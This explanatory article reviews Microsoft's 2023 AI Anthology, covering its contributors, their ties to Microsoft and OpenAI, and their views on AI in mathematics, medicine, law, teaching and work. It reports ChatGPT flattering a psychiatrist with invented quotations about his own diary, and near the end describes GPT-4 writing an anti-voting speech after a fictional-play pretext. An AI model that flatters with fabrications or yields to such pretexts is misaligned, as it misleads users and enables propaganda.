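# Eric Horvitz's AI Anthology: twenty essays on advanced AI from 2023

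## What is the AI Anthology, and how was it made?

The AI Anthology is a set of twenty short essays about advanced artificial intelligence that Microsoft published online between 29 May and 26 June 2023. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, edited it. He invited people from medicine, law, economics, psychology, education and the sciences to try GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and to write about what it and later systems could mean for human flourishing. Flourishing here means living well, with meaning, agency and relationships as well as comfort. In one of the essays, *What should we want from machines?*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) traces the idea to Aristotle's *eudaimonia*.

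Horvitz is a computer scientist known for work on how AI systems can act sensibly in an open and uncertain world. His website lists many public roles. He was founding chair of the Partnership on AI, where companies and civil society groups discuss the technology's effects, and served on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which advises the White House.

GPT-4 is a large language model. Engineers build such a model by having a program predict each next word or piece of a word in a very large amount of text, based on what came before. After each prediction, they adjust the program's internal numbers slightly to make the piece that actually came next more probable. The finished model answers a question by repeatedly picking a likely next piece and adding it to the text. This procedure doesn't check sentences against the facts, so a model can make up false statements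 that read as fluently as true ones. Researchers call these hallucinations. OpenAI also trains the model further, using people's ratings of sample answers to make it more likely to give replies that people prefer. It released GPT-4 to the public on 14 March 2023. GPT-3.5, its predecessor, already had tens of millions of users through the chat service ChatGPT.

### From a confidential review to an invitation

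Horvitz first used GPT-4 in the autumn of 2022, months before the public could. He chaired Aether, Microsoft's internal committee on responsible AI, and OpenAI had given the committee's leaders and engineers early access so that they could look for problems. *Reflections on AI and the future of human flourishing* (Horvitz, 2023), his introduction to the collection, describes a broad analysis of the model's abilities and of the problems with safety, accuracy, privacy and fairness that products built on it might cause. The committee worked from AI principles it had drawn up with Microsoft's leadership in 2017. Others at the company also had access, including Peter Lee, its head of research, who recalls using the model that autumn while OpenAI was still developing it in secret (Lee, in *First Contact*).

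While his colleagues tested GPT-4 for safety and fairness, Horvitz tried it on hard problems in medicine, education and science. He was "awestruck". The jump from GPT-3.5 reminded him of a phase transition, an abrupt change of state such as water freezing, and he called GPT-4 a polymath because it could connect ideas from fields that are rarely combined. These are his own impressions, and he was an executive of a company with a large stake in the model's success. However, "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a long technical paper he co-wrote, argues for a similar view using worked examples.

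He also had worries, which his introduction poses as six questions. How would people react once AI could rival their intellectual and artistic work? How would it affect their sense of who they are, and their jobs? Who would credit the artists and writers whose work the systems learn from? How might malicious people use the technology, and what unintended harm might it cause? All six questions are about how people use AI or respond to it, rather than about AI systems pursuing their own aims.

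The theme of flourishing came from Horvitz's Tanner Lecture at the University of Michigan in November 2022, part of an endowed series on human values. The lecture was titled "Arc of Intelligence: Humanity and its Tools of Reason and Imagination". With OpenAI's support, he and Microsoft then invited twenty experts to take up the theme. Horvitz presents the anthology as building on the lecture, and his introduction places AI in a line of inventions that starts with shared language and includes the printing press, the steam engine and the internet.

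### The brief

Each contributor received confidential access to GPT-4 and three case studies, in education, science and medicine, which Horvitz had drawn from his own sessions with the model. Microsoft (2023) says on the collection's contents page that it offered the case studies to inspire ideas. Contributors were then asked "How might this technology and its successors contribute to human flourishing?" and how society might "best guide the technology to achieve maximal benefits for humanity".

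Both questions favor optimistic answers. The first presupposes that the technology will contribute something good and leaves open only how. The second lets an author discuss harm as an obstacle to the largest benefit, but someone who thinks that companies should build such systems much later, or never, has to reject its premise first. Horvitz did not turn his own six worries into questions for the authors. He writes openly that the questions stress long-term thinking and "maintaining an optimistic perspective" on what AI could do for people. In *The AI Anthology*, the trade journalist Chris McKay (2023) described the project as grounded in optimism at a time when many people feared the technology.

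Asking this way can be defended. In the spring of 2023 people needed little prompting to voice fears about AI, and the historian Ada Palmer (2023), in *We are an information revolution species*, complains that most discussion of it had been "doom and gloom". Asking about benefits can also draw concrete proposals from people who would otherwise have written general warnings. The authors didn't have to accept the premise, and Acemoglu treated flourishing as a test that current language models might fail.

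The wording probably had more effect on which topics an essay put first and last. In *Reinventing deliberation*, the physicist Saul Perlmutter (2023) mentions misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what people want from it, only in his final paragraph, where he sets it aside as "a topic for another deliberation". Length may explain some of this, since the essays run to roughly 600 to 1,500 words, enough to develop one idea at most.

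### Early access and informal tests

Microsoft states that the contributors explored GPT-4 before its public release. But the mathematician Terence Tao (2023) wrote on his blog that he was invited to evaluate an "early access version" in March, and OpenAI released the model on March 14, so he had less than two weeks of early access, if he had any. Others may have begun sooner, but Horvitz gives no dates. At least part of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's *A generative moment* was written after the release, because it opens with the remark that quite a few people had spent recent months asking what GPT-4 is. By the time the first essays appeared, paying ChatGPT subscribers had been able to use the model for almost eleven weeks, so readers could try the contributors' experiments.

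Those experiments were informal. Acemoglu, a self-described sceptic about current AI, spent several hours with the model. The geophysicist Marcia McNutt, in *Primed for disappointment*, asked GPT-4 the same questions that had led GPT-3.5 to invent honours for her colleagues. Cuéllar, a lawyer, asked for hip hop verses that combined a set of safety principles for genetic engineering with the fate of the Jedi in *Star Wars*. Nita Farahany (2023), in *Cultivating cognitive liberty in the age of generative AI*, had the model summarise scientific articles and discuss philosophical puzzles, and it gave her useful sources and some fabricated facts. Sonja Lyubomirsky, in *Everything everywhere all at once*, reports that an acquaintance compared a first session with GPT-4 to seeing the face of God.

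Several contributors used GPT-4 in their essays. John Anderson, in *Generative AI in engineering education*, had it edit a draft and found that it mostly changed his choice of words. Alec Gallimore (2023), in *Advanced AI*, quotes its replies at length and corrects one of them. Tao went furthest by having GPT-4 write a competing essay from the same two questions he answered in *Embracing change and resetting expectations*. He then gave it his text and asked it to rewrite its essay in his style. He judged the results "reasonably well written and on topic, but not exceptional in content".

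The contributors chose their own prompts and graded the answers themselves, without a shared test or a comparison group. Their essays therefore offer expert impressions, whose value depends on how well each author could recognise a wrong answer. They could do that very well within their own fields. McNutt, for example, caught GPT-4 confusing the age of a volcano with the age of the sea floor beneath it, a mistake that most AI researchers would have missed.

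Microsoft's *Reflections on AI and the future of human flourishing*, the version of Horvitz's introduction on the company's official blog, gives the publication schedule as four new essays at the beginning of each week. The first four, on 29 May, were Gallimore's, Palmer's, Gillian Hadfield's *AI's Striding Edge* and Robert Wachter's *Will GPT-4 be the technology that finally transforms healthcare for the better?* Their suggested citations are dated 30 May, the day the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which Horvitz signed. Acemoglu's and Perlmutter's essays followed on 5 June, Cuéllar's and Tao's on 12 June, and Farahany's on 19 June, along with James Pennebaker's *GPT as a Friend* (2023). The set was complete on 26 June.

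### The twenty contributors

The table follows the six groups on Microsoft's contents page and gives the posts the contributors held, or had retired from, in 2023. Essay titles are in italics, and the contents page's short labels for essays are in quotation marks.

| Field | Contributor | Post | Essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and economics | Daron Acemoglu | Economist, MIT | *What should we want from machines?* |
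| | Colin Mayer | Emeritus professor, Oxford | "Amplifying ethics" |
| | Anzetse Were | Development economist | "Ethical AI for Africa" |
| Education and history | Kristen DiCerbo | Chief learning officer, Khan Academy | "Cognitive engagement" |
| | Alec Gallimore | Dean of engineering, Michigan | *Advanced AI: Our next odyssey?* |
| | Ada Palmer | Historian, Chicago | *We are an information revolution species* |
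| Engineering, mathematics and science | John Anderson | President, National Academy of Engineering | *Generative AI in engineering education* |
| | Marcia McNutt | President, National Academy of Sciences | *Primed for disappointment* |
| | Saul Perlmutter | Physicist, Berkeley | *Reinventing deliberation* |
| | Terence Tao | Mathematician, UCLA | *Embracing change and resetting expectations* |
| Healthcare | Yaa Kumah-Crystal | Biomedical informatics and pediatric endocrinology, Vanderbilt | "Power to transform" |
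| | Trevor Mundel | President of global health, Gates Foundation | "Global health equity" |
| | Natalie Pageler | Chief medical information officer, Stanford Medicine Children's Health | "Enabling human connection" |
| | Robert Wachter | Chair of medicine, UC San Francisco | *Will GPT-4 be the technology that finally transforms healthcare for the better?* |
| Law | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | *A generative moment* |
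| | Nita Farahany | Law and philosophy, Duke | *Cultivating cognitive liberty in the age of generative AI* |
| | Gillian Hadfield | Law and economics, Toronto | *AI's Striding Edge* |
| Mental health and wellbeing | Tom Insel | Psychiatrist and neuroscientist | "Telehealth-2.0 revolution" |
| | Sonja Lyubomirsky | Psychologist, UC Riverside | *Everything everywhere all at once* |
| | James Pennebaker | Emeritus psychologist, UT Austin | *GPT as a Friend* |

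The group is very senior and includes the heads of two American national academies, a Nobel laureate in physics (Perlmutter), a Fields Medalist in mathematics (Tao) and a former justice of California's Supreme Court (Cuéllar). Health is the most common field, with seven authors, counting those in mental health. Seventeen of the twenty worked in the United States; the exceptions are Mayer, Hadfield and Were, who has spent her career on African development.

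No contributor worked mainly on technical AI safety, the study of how to stop AI systems from behaving in ways their makers do not intend. Hadfield came closest, since she held an AI chair at the Vector Institute in Toronto and directed a university institute on technology and society, but her field is law and economics.

Acemoglu is the one prominent critic of the industry. He had just published *Power and Progress*, a book on technology and prosperity written with Simon Johnson, and he writes in his essay that the changes he wants would mean an overhaul of the tech industry and smaller fortunes for its leaders. He objects to automation that takes work and power away from people, which is a different concern from losing control over AI. The collection has no essays by researchers who had made their names documenting bias in language models. It also has none by illustrators, musicians or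 trade unionists, even though Horvitz himself worried about credit for artists and the future of jobs. Palmer, who writes science fiction novels as well as history, is the closest the collection has to a working artist.

Horvitz chose authors from many disciplines, which was a good way to judge what GPT-4 could already do in a clinic or a classroom. It worked less well for the other half of his first question, about the model's "successors", because knowing geology or contract law gives an author no special insight into how a much stronger system would behave.

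### How independent were the authors?

Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor when it published the essays, and it was already building OpenAI's models into its own products. Both companies benefited from having twenty eminent people take GPT-4 seriously, whatever any one essay argued. Horvitz states that participation was voluntary and unpaid, that the authors alone are responsible for their arguments, and that their views are not necessarily those of Microsoft or OpenAI. The lack of a fee removes the most direct kind of influence, but Microsoft still decided whom to invite, what to show them first and what to ask.

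Some contributors also had ties to Microsoft or OpenAI. According to a formal disclosure at the end of Cuéllar's essay, Microsoft had given money to the Carnegie Endowment in the past, and Penny Pritzker, who chaired Carnegie's board, also sat on Microsoft's. The disclosure states that these facts played no part in the invitation. Hadfield had a more direct tie to OpenAI. According to the biography under her essay, she had been a senior adviser to its policy research team since 2018. This is relevant to her argument because she names three companies, Casetext, Harvey and Ironclad, that were working with OpenAI on legal tools of the kind she recommends.

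Wachter advises several digital health companies, according to his biography, and he predicts in his essay that health care will need new companies to put AI to use. Pennebaker co-founded Receptiviti, a text-analysis business. DiCerbo's employer, Khan Academy, had announced a GPT-4 tutor on the day the model was released. Mundel worked for Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates's foundation.

The remaining connections are collegial and much weaker. Tao, Perlmutter and Horvitz all served on PCAST. Gallimore was a dean at the university where Horvitz had given his Tanner Lecture a few months earlier. Acemoglu thanks Glen Weyl for comments, and Weyl founded a research group at Microsoft, according to the author note in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, his essay with Evans. Links like these are hard to avoid among people this senior, and easy to forget. McNutt observes in her essay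 that candidates for expert panels sometimes overlook associations that others might see as a source of bias.

Contributors with closer ties to the companies are not consistently more enthusiastic about AI. Hadfield, who has the closest link to OpenAI, compares the rise of language models to a walk along a narrow mountain ridge from which even experienced hikers fall to their deaths. She also objects that only lawyers and their corporate clients can use the legal tools she describes. Palmer, whose page lists no tie to either company, is among the most hopeful of the twenty.

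## What did contributors think AI could do for science, medicine, law and education?

Most of the contributors who wrote about these fields hoped that language models would make expertise available where it is now scarce. Wachter notes that billions of people have no access to an experienced physician. Hadfield cites a United Nations figure of more than 4 billion people with little or no basic legal protection. DiCerbo (2023), in *AI, education, and humanity*, thinks the world cannot supply all the tutors and teachers that interactive learning would require. Palmer's hopes for creative work and Perlmutter's for public deliberation don't rest on a shortage of expertise.

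People who can't reach an expert usually can't check an expert's answer either. This problem is least serious in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

### Mathematics

Tao began by writing precise prompts for GPT-4, as a programmer would, but got better results when he "simply threw lots of raw text at the AI". Given the first few pages of a new mathematics paper, the model produced half a dozen questions that an expert might ask at a talk. The model was much weaker at doing mathematics itself. Its answers read so much like an expert's that he could no longer spot a hopeless argument by its style, and had to check it line by line for substance. But even the nonsense often mentioned relevant concepts, and an expert could sometimes rework a failed idea into a correct argument.

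He expected that by 2026 AI would be a "trustworthy co-author" for researchers in mathematics and many other fields, provided that it was used properly and connected to formal proof verifiers, internet search and software for symbolic mathematics.

Tao also published GPT-4's attempts at the same essay on his blog, under the heading *GPT-4 generated article*. The first version offered three principles (ethical development, education and global partnerships) that would suit almost any technology. After Tao supplied his draft, the second version repeated his concerns about journals and graduate teaching, then added three principles again. It changed the AI co-author in his forecast to "equal and trustworthy partners", with no date and no mention of proper use. The third version edited his text directly but also dropped the date, so neither rewrite kept a forecast that readers could later test.

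In September 2024 Tao compared an earlier OpenAI model to "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". By March 2026 he considered AI "ready for primetime" in mathematics and theoretical physics because it "saves more time than it wastes", according to *Terence Tao* (Nicholson, 2026), a write-up on OpenAI's own forum. He was using it to search the literature, write code, draw figures and test whether an idea was worth pursuing. He still described the models as assistants rather than peers, and warned that a polished argument could hide a weak step. His remedy was Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. His trust in AI as a "trustworthy co-author" therefore depended largely on this checking, as his 2023 conditions implied.

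Opinions changed quickly after that. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, records that the Fields Medalist Hugo Duminil-Copin said in an interview published in December 2025 that he found AI useful mainly for writing and transcription. In August 2026 he said that the best models surpassed him on some tasks.

Two results from November 2026 allow a closer comparison with Tao's forecast. The first concerns the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Three mathematicians, with heavy AI assistance, proved that a flow can break down in finite time even when no outside force acts on it. Tao (2026) noted on 20 November, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, that they wrote a human-readable proof and a version in Lean. Their work with AI is close to the co-authorship he had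 described.

The second is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how often prime numbers occur. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that he published no ordinary paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checkers had accepted the proof, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

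For mathematics, Tao's 2023 forecast was right about the tools and too cautious about what they would achieve. Alpöge's proof took months of expert-guided work, which fits his condition that the tools be used properly. But in *Math 2.0*, a set of slides from October, Tao (2026) observes that solving an open problem increasingly takes no special expertise from the person writing the prompt. He explains that mathematics went first because a proof is objectively verifiable, needs no experiments, and builds on a large digital literature. He finds AI far less capable on tasks without these features, so the second half of his forecast, about "many other fields", has much weaker support.

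Tao also asked in 2023 how journals and graduate schools would cope, and predicted "heated debates". He joined one in September 2026, when he and 24 other Fields Medalists signed a declaration, which Tao (2026) published on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories accept that AI can solve major problems. They object that companies rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly or credit earlier work, and that solving problems was only ever a proxy for understanding. Mathematicians have certified the Riemann proof, for example, but will need months or years to extract its ideas.

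### Research in the other sciences

McNutt was more cautious about AI in other sciences, few of which have anything like Lean. She had found GPT-3.5 unreliable about people and wrong about a basic geological question that scientists had settled more than fifty years earlier. GPT-4 did far better on the same queries, which persuaded her that "we are at the dawn of AI research assistants". She got promising results when she tried it on four tasks: helping schoolteachers who have no science degree, listing background reading, drafting memoirs of deceased academy members, and searching public information for conflicts of interest.

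The last two jobs depend on facts about individuals, and GPT-3.5 had invented such facts. She proposed that colleagues and family check drafts of the memoirs. A conflict search is harder to check. An invented link could keep a scientist off a panel, and nobody would notice a real link that the model had missed.

McNutt had three worries. Researchers might lose the skill of weighing conflicting arguments, although she recalled similar fears about pocket calculators and expected the time saved to outweigh this loss. The models also left no trail of evidence, whereas a teacher can ask a student to show the working. Finally, a model can't defend its claims as a scientist must, which is why journals had refused to list GPT-4 as a co-author. She noticed that this was inconsistent with their asking authors to flag GPT-4's text to prevent plagiarism, since that treats the model as a person whose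 words can be stolen.

She offered as a model a meeting held nearly fifty years earlier at Asilomar in California, where researchers drew up voluntary guidelines for recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. She saw AI as another chance for the research community to agree on how to proceed, and she later worked with Horvitz on principles for AI in science. The precedent suits the use of AI in research, which scientists and journals control, better than it suits the development of AI. The biologists at Asilomar were setting limits on their own experiments, while the strongest language models come from companies that academic scientists don't run.

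### Medicine

Wachter gave GPT-4 a series of very hard clinical cases and judged its reasoning close to that of "a very good medical resident", a qualified doctor still in specialist training. He wrote that diagnosis is the hardest thing to ask of medical AI. He was confident that AI would sooner automate much of the billing, documentation, scheduling and supply management that occupies many staff. He thought larger gains would come if people could take on work that now needs someone more specialised, with patients managing some conditions themselves and one radiologist doing the work of five. He expected these benefits to arrive but wouldn't guess whether they would take "two years or twenty".

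Wachter's own hospital system is adopting AI in the order he expected. In Ford's *Is AI the Cure for Health Care's Biggest Challenges?*, an interview in the university's magazine, he says that every doctor there has access to an AI scribe, which writes notes during appointments. Software to summarise patient charts was due next, followed by help with diagnosis and treatment. He still thought AI lacked judgment, and he had seen ChatGPT give both spectacular and dangerous answers.

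In simulations, diagnosis has advanced much further. Microsoft published a study in *Science* on 22 October 2026 and announced it in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Its system, MAI-DxO, runs several AI "doctors" as a panel. They propose diagnoses, debate and check them, and weigh the likely value of each further test against its cost. 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report, gives the results on 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and on a second set drawn from emergency admissions in the United States:

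| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% correct | 22% without references; 36% with textbooks and web search |
| Emergency admissions | 80% correct | 47% |

These figures are well above the level of Wachter's resident, but they come from a simulation that did not establish any effect on patients, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes. The physicians were generalists, and the Korean report cites an objection from the news site TechCrunch that hospitals send cases this hard to specialists or teams. Microsoft was also testing its own system, and has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

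The study also compares AI alone with doctors alone, whereas Wachter expected a doctor to approve or change what the AI recommends. The system got about one in six of the journal cases wrong. A generalist who solves about a third of such cases, even with reference books, would have trouble telling which of its answers are wrong.

On easier work, the problem is boredom. Wachter asked how clinicians could stay alert "when the AI is correct 98 percent of the time". He also asked who would take over when the technology failed. Several deadly air crashes had happened after usually reliable systems failed and inexperienced pilots couldn't fly without them.

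Some evidence now supports him. In the interview he describes a study in which experienced gastroenterologists used AI for three months to highlight precancerous lesions during colonoscopies. When the researchers switched it off, the doctors had become significantly worse at finding lesions unaided. The study tested one visual task, so it doesn't show that diagnostic reasoning fades in the same way. Wachter also fears "never-skilling", in which trainees don't acquire a skill at all. He suggests that medical AI may need to give wrong answers on purpose occasionally, like the fake phishing emails companies send their staff. A hospital would then need a reliable way to stop each planted error before it reached a patient.

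The balance of risks changes when no specialist is available. In *Quiet connections*, Kumah-Crystal (2023) describes receiving a photograph of her grandmother's handwritten hearing report from Ghana. She converted it to text with an app and pasted the garbled result into GPT-4, which corrected misread words such as "sensorineural" and helped her explain to the family that her grandmother's hearing loss was age-related and that hearing aids would help. She is a physician in another specialty, so she could judge whether the explanation made sense.

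Mundel (2023), in *AI can help close the global health and development equity gap*, imagines similar help for HIV peer coaches in South Africa and malaria workers in Mozambique. He argues that poorer countries have the most to gain, provided local communities shape the tools and decide how much bias is acceptable. Two months after his essay, his employer, the Gates Foundation, announced a $5 million programme of 48 language-model projects. Shaffer, Alenichev and Faure (2023), in *The Gates Foundation's new AI initiative*, criticised the programme as another "magic bullet" for problems with political and historical roots.

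### Mental health

Insel (2023), in *Generative AI and mental health*, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, calls his field a "data-free zone". Psychiatrists diagnose from language and behaviour, yet rarely measure either, so they can't easily tell whether a treatment is working. Because language models work with language, he thought that AI might change mental health care more than any other part of medicine. He proposed four areas for research:

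- Software could score a patient's mood, thinking and behaviour at every remote appointment and track the scores over time.
- Models could judge how severe a crisis is and support the responders, many of them volunteers, on the US crisis line 988.
- Clinicians could ask for advice on treatment decisions.
- Chatbots could deliver highly structured treatments such as cognitive behaviour therapy.

Insel found the third use the most surprisingly helpful. He asked GPT-4 about a 27-year-old woman with bipolar disorder who was worried about gaining weight on lithium before her wedding. The model summarised the research and listed other drugs. It then advised her to "keep her eyes on the prize", because marriage to a supportive spouse might matter more than the risk of a manic episode without lithium. Insel took this as a sign that GPT-4 could synthesise information as well as summarise it. The advice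 is questionable, since a manic episode could damage the marriage. An experienced psychiatrist would see that at once, but Insel hoped to give the same tool to case managers and crisis-line volunteers.

Insel was already cautious about chatbot therapy in 2023, noting that patients usually stay engaged only when a human therapist is involved. He became more worried after a later experiment, described in *I Shared 266 Pages of My Life with ChatGPT*, in which he uploaded twelve years of his diary and asked for its themes. ChatGPT returned a flattering portrait of a man who had moved "from mastery to mindfulness", supported by invented quotations. When he asked about 2014 and 2015 alone, he got essentially the same story, as if the change had already been complete a decade earlier. Although he is a psychiatrist and was reading about his own life, he took a full day to see that the analysis was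 nonsense.

In 2023 Insel saw an advantage in patients not feeling a need to please a bot. He later worried that bots are too eager to please, when therapy should help people face what they are avoiding, and he wants safeguards "yesterday". He is still enthusiastic about AI. He has a company that makes AI tools for clinicians, and he advises a firm that is building a therapy chatbot. These interests give him a reason to prefer specialised products to ChatGPT, but they also make his alarm harder to dismiss as hostility to AI. His four proposals don't all carry the same risk, because a clinician stands between the software and the patient when AI scores sessions, but not when a patient uses a chatbot alone.

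### Legal help

For a decade, Hadfield had held up her phone at law conferences and asked why it had no app that could photograph a legal document and explain, in her own language, what it meant and what to do next. Her everyday examples include an employer who demands unpaid overtime and a landlord who tries to evict a tenant unlawfully. The consequences can be severe. In Ferguson, Missouri, a city of 21,000 people, federal investigators found 16,000 outstanding arrest warrants. She attributes these to systemic abuses such as bogus court notices.

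She wrote that GPT-4 was "not a lawyer in everyone's pocket" because it could invent cases or apply the wrong jurisdiction's law. But she thought a model trained on the relevant cases and statutes, and made to check and cite its sources, could already do the job. "The only problem", in her view, was that companies offered such tools only to lawyers and their corporate clients. In most places only licensed lawyers may give legal advice, so a company that sells it directly to the public takes a legal risk. She wanted regulators to license the technology itself, and pointed to a blueprint she had helped Utah's Supreme Court develop in 2019, which the state put into effect in 2020.

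She doesn't discuss one argument for limiting the tools to lawyers, which is that it protects people from bad answers. A lawyer can look up a citation and discard a false one, while a tenant facing eviction probably can't. Licensing would have to provide that protection another way, for example by testing each tool on the kinds of dispute it is meant to handle. But many of the people she has in mind would otherwise get no advice at all, and an imperfect tool may well be better than that.

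General chatbots can now do what Hadfield wanted from an app, but without the approved sources and licensing standards that she thought would make it safe. OpenAI gave ChatGPT the ability to read images in the autumn of 2023, so anyone can now photograph a court notice and ask what it means.

### Teaching

In education, the user often can't check the AI's answer, since a student who could do so reliably would have little left to learn. Anderson, a former engineering professor, gave GPT-4 two undergraduate problems, one on the heat capacity of a material and one on turbulent flow through a pipe. He gave both solutions an "A" for their correct answers and clear working. He saw at once that students could now hand in perfect homework without learning what it was meant to teach, and he left it to teachers to find creative ways round this.

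Gallimore asked GPT-4 what engineering education would look like in 2030 and 2050 and found the reply remarkable but "short on specifics". He hoped that students would learn to question AI output and check it for errors and bias. But he wondered whether students develop analytical skill by doing the routine work that AI removes.

Like McNutt, both men compare AI with the calculator. Anderson recalls that his college banned calculators from exams in the early 1970s and dropped the ban three years later. But a calculator almost never gets a sum wrong, so its users don't have to supervise it, which makes the comparison too reassuring. The pilots Wachter describes are a closer match, because they relied on systems that usually worked and had to take over when those systems failed.

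DiCerbo's essay has the most detailed account of how AI might teach without doing the work for the student. She uses a framework by the learning scientist Micki Chi and colleagues, in which people learn more as they move from receiving information to acting on it, then producing something new, and finally building on another person's ideas in conversation. Earlier teaching software offered a choice of canned replies and couldn't support the last stage. A language model can ask a student to justify a step in a calculation, or take either side of a debate. She adds that it can't replace a teacher who cares whether the student succeeds, and that such care is known to predict success.

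She knew the technology better than most contributors. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Change Schools & Change How We Test Students* (Toppo, 2025) reports that OpenAI gave Khan Academy access to GPT-4 in the autumn of 2022 because it wanted help training the model to pass an advanced school biology exam. Her main practical worry was that the cost of running the models would keep them from teachers and learners in poorer communities. Microsoft's *Enhancing the future of education with Khan Academy* (2024) reports that in May 2024 Khan Academy made Khanmigo for Teachers, its AI assistant for planning and running lessons, free in the United States. It became free in dozens of other countries that August. The free version was for teachers, so it did not resolve the cost to learners.

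## What risks did contributors see, and what did they want done?

Palmer and Acemoglu both want ordinary people to gain from AI, and both think large companies keep too much of the profit from technology. They disagree about what has to change: Palmer would reform society through safety nets and copyright law and leave the technology alone, while Acemoglu thinks companies are building the wrong kind of AI, so sharing its proceeds more fairly would not be enough.

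### Work and the design of AI

Palmer, arguing from precedent, thinks people have lived through one long information revolution for about twenty generations. In her account, none of its earlier stages came all at once, though people could see enormous changes within a lifetime. In 1517, London printers were selling Martin Luther's Ninety-Five Theses seventeen days after he released them in Germany, at a time when people could still remember scribes taking six months to make one book. New tools threatened the livelihoods of scribes, quill-makers and typists in turn. But when the spreadsheet did in seconds what had taken accountants weeks, they learned to use it and took on more work.

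She expects the AI revolution to be faster than the one that printing began and to threaten livelihoods too, including those of app-makers, but she thinks societies now know how to prepare. She wants safety nets, retraining and changes to copyright, and she mentions a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. In her view, artists already struggle because copyright mainly serves monopolies, and most of the profit from a hit song goes to shareholders. She compares AI to an elixir poured into a leaky cup, and says the cup needs fixing. That is a fair point about who gets paid, but AI could still make the problem worse. An actor who already needs a second job may lose acting work if anyone can generate a convincing performance for free.

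AI may also differ from the machines in her precedents, which each took over one task and left related tasks that only people could do. The accountant stopped adding up columns but still had to decide which figures mattered. If AI learns the related tasks as fast as people can, retraining will prepare people for jobs that also disappear. Tao's remark that AI needs less and less expert prompting to work on open mathematical problems suggests that even very advanced skills may not stay scarce.

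Palmer's example from law shows a more immediate problem. She expects AI to let a poor client get the necessary documents with one hour of a lawyer's time instead of ten. Lawyers would need ten times as many clients to fill the same hours. The unmet need that Hadfield describes suggests that those clients exist, though many could pay very little. In a field with less unmet need, fewer people would do the work. Cuéllar, who is more doubtful than Palmer, sees no guarantee that AI will take over "just the right portions of people's jobs" to make them more productive without widespread disruption. Even if the gains clearly exceed the losses, he isn't sure that societies will find good ways to help people move into other work.

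A basic income is the part of Palmer's programme that would still work if retraining failed. But it replaces only wages, and Acemoglu is mostly concerned about what else people would lose.

Acemoglu asks readers to imagine a drug called fantasia that lengthens life, makes people healthier, stronger and happier, and removes most of their need for food and goods. People who take it can enjoy lying in bed or playing video games all day, but it also leads them to withdraw from one another, from politics and from economic activity. Acemoglu thinks most people would neither take fantasia nor release it on everyone else. If he is right, people want more than health, comfort and pleasure, and a technology could supply all three and still leave its users worse off. He fears that language models could do this by taking over the analytical, written and creative work that many people find meaningful.

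The thought experiment shows that this outcome is possible, not that it is likely. Fantasia makes people withdraw by definition, whereas a language model can also relieve them of work they never valued, such as the hospital billing that Wachter hoped to automate. Acemoglu, like Palmer, takes his evidence from history. He writes that industrial robots, office software and simple social media algorithms have already increased inequality, and that automation has put millions of people out of work and led some to withdraw from social life. He contrasts this with the first eight decades of the twentieth century, when new technology created new tasks for workers and they shared widely in the growth. On this reading, a good outcome depends on which technologies companies choose to develop, and helping those who lose out afterwards can't fully make up for a bad choice.

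His alternative is "machine usefulness", an idea from his book with Simon Johnson. He thinks the field went wrong when it followed the British mathematician Alan Turing in asking how intelligent a machine could be. He would ask instead how much it adds to what people can do, as the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart did. In his examples, AI could give radiologists better information instead of replacing them, help nurses diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, and give electricians expert advice on harder problems. But usefulness depends partly on whose job one considers, because a tool that lets nurses diagnose patients also takes work from doctors.

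Acemoglu also calls for a new architecture for language models, which he admits may be his most controversial proposal. He uses "architecture" loosely, mostly to describe how a model should behave rather than how its network is built. He wants the model's role to be that of a personalised Wikipedia, "not that of a guru". It should give recommendations together with their context, their reliability and the range of opposing views, and let the user decide.

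He doesn't explain what engineers would have to change inside a model to get this behaviour, but some of it needs no new architecture. Developers can train the same network to sound more or less certain, and can connect it to sources. McNutt already found that GPT-4 worded its answers cautiously and gave no opinion on questions that science alone can't settle. Getting a model to state accurately how reliable its answers are is much harder. A model that hallucinates has no simple way to detect which of its statements are false, even when it is told to flag them.

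Acemoglu also doesn't explain how to make the industry change. He predicts that its leaders would make smaller fortunes, which gives them a reason to refuse, but his essay proposes no tax, law or subsidy to overcome their resistance. A legislature could pass Palmer's policies, but they would leave the design of AI to the companies.

The other two contributors in the business and economics group also wrote about ethics. Microsoft describes Mayer's essay as an analysis of "the importance of scrupulous decisions" and Were's as an account of why ethical AI matters.

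### Influence over minds

Palmer is relaxed about propaganda too. She notes that people worried about fake news in Shakespeare's time, and that in 1835 *The New York Sun* ran stories about men on the Moon. She argues that each generation learns to see through the latest tricks, and cites the way people now chuckle at old advertisements. But today's laughter doesn't show that the original audience saw through those advertisements, and modern advertising still sells things.

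In a small experiment, Palmer also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for a speech in favour of taking the vote away from the poor. GPT-3.5 wrote one. GPT-4 refused until she told it that a villain would deliver the speech in a play that ended up supporting voting rights. Palmer sees the refusal as progress and hopes that later versions will be harder to trick. But the play was a made-up excuse, and a real propagandist could have used it too.

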